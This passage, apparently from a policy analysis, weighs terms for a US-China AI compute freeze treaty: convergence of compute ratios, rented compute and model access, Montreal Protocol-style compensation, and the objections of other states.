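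Convergence most directly addresses the complaint that a freeze locks in a lead. Climate negotiators have long discussed a plan called contraction and convergence, in which total emissions fall while each country's emissions per person move towards the same level by an agreed date. For AI, the leader could keep its 10 units of compute while the follower grew from 1 to 3.3. This would reduce the ratio from 10:1 to about 3:1 and raise the two countries' total compute by only about 21%.

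But convergence gives the leader a declining state's motive to act early. The worked example for an equal cap, in which each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of compute, gives a rough idea of how far convergence could go. The leader can expect 8.1 from fighting now. If the ratio falls to 3:1 in one step, it can get up to 8.65 from peace, so a deal is possible. If the ratio falls to 2:1, it can get only 7.9, so it fights. The switch from peace to war comes at about 2.2:1. A slower schedule could narrow the gap further, so a lot of partial convergence may be possible even if the leader fears full equality.

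Shared access would change the balance without moving any chips. If the leader had 10 units of compute and rented 1 to a follower that had 1, the ratio of compute each could use would fall from 10:1 to 4.5:1, and the leader would earn rent. The leader could also share finished models, at the risk that the follower would copy their abilities or use them for military purposes. Beijing would probably value either kind of access much less than its own chips, because Washington could withdraw access in a crisis and self-reliance is already Chinese policy.

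Compensation has worked elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that covered many of those countries' extra costs. But money would not protect China if a 10:1 lead in compute proved militarily decisive. The United States might also hesitate to pay a rival that could spend the money on weapons. Relaxing controls on chips for uses that the treaty did not limit might suit both sides better, if inspectors could keep those chips out of AI data centres.

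Other states have their own complaint, because the United States and China would be deciding how much AI the world may have. If the freeze applied to them as well, most would be fixed near zero, and India could raise nearly the same objection it made to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If they were given seats on the treaty's council, the United States and China would both lose some control. The other states might accept strict limits more readily if they could also vote on access to the leaders' systems, because many of them need that access more than they need chips.

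The terms would work better together than separately. For example, a freeze could last five years and then slowly raise China's allowance, moving the ratio from 10:1 towards 3:1 unless the two governments agreed on something else. China would know that the 10:1 ratio was not permanent, and the United States would have a reason to negotiate before the five years were up. American leaders would be giving up part of a lead they might otherwise extend, so they would have to believe that an open race was dangerous even for the country most likely to win it.
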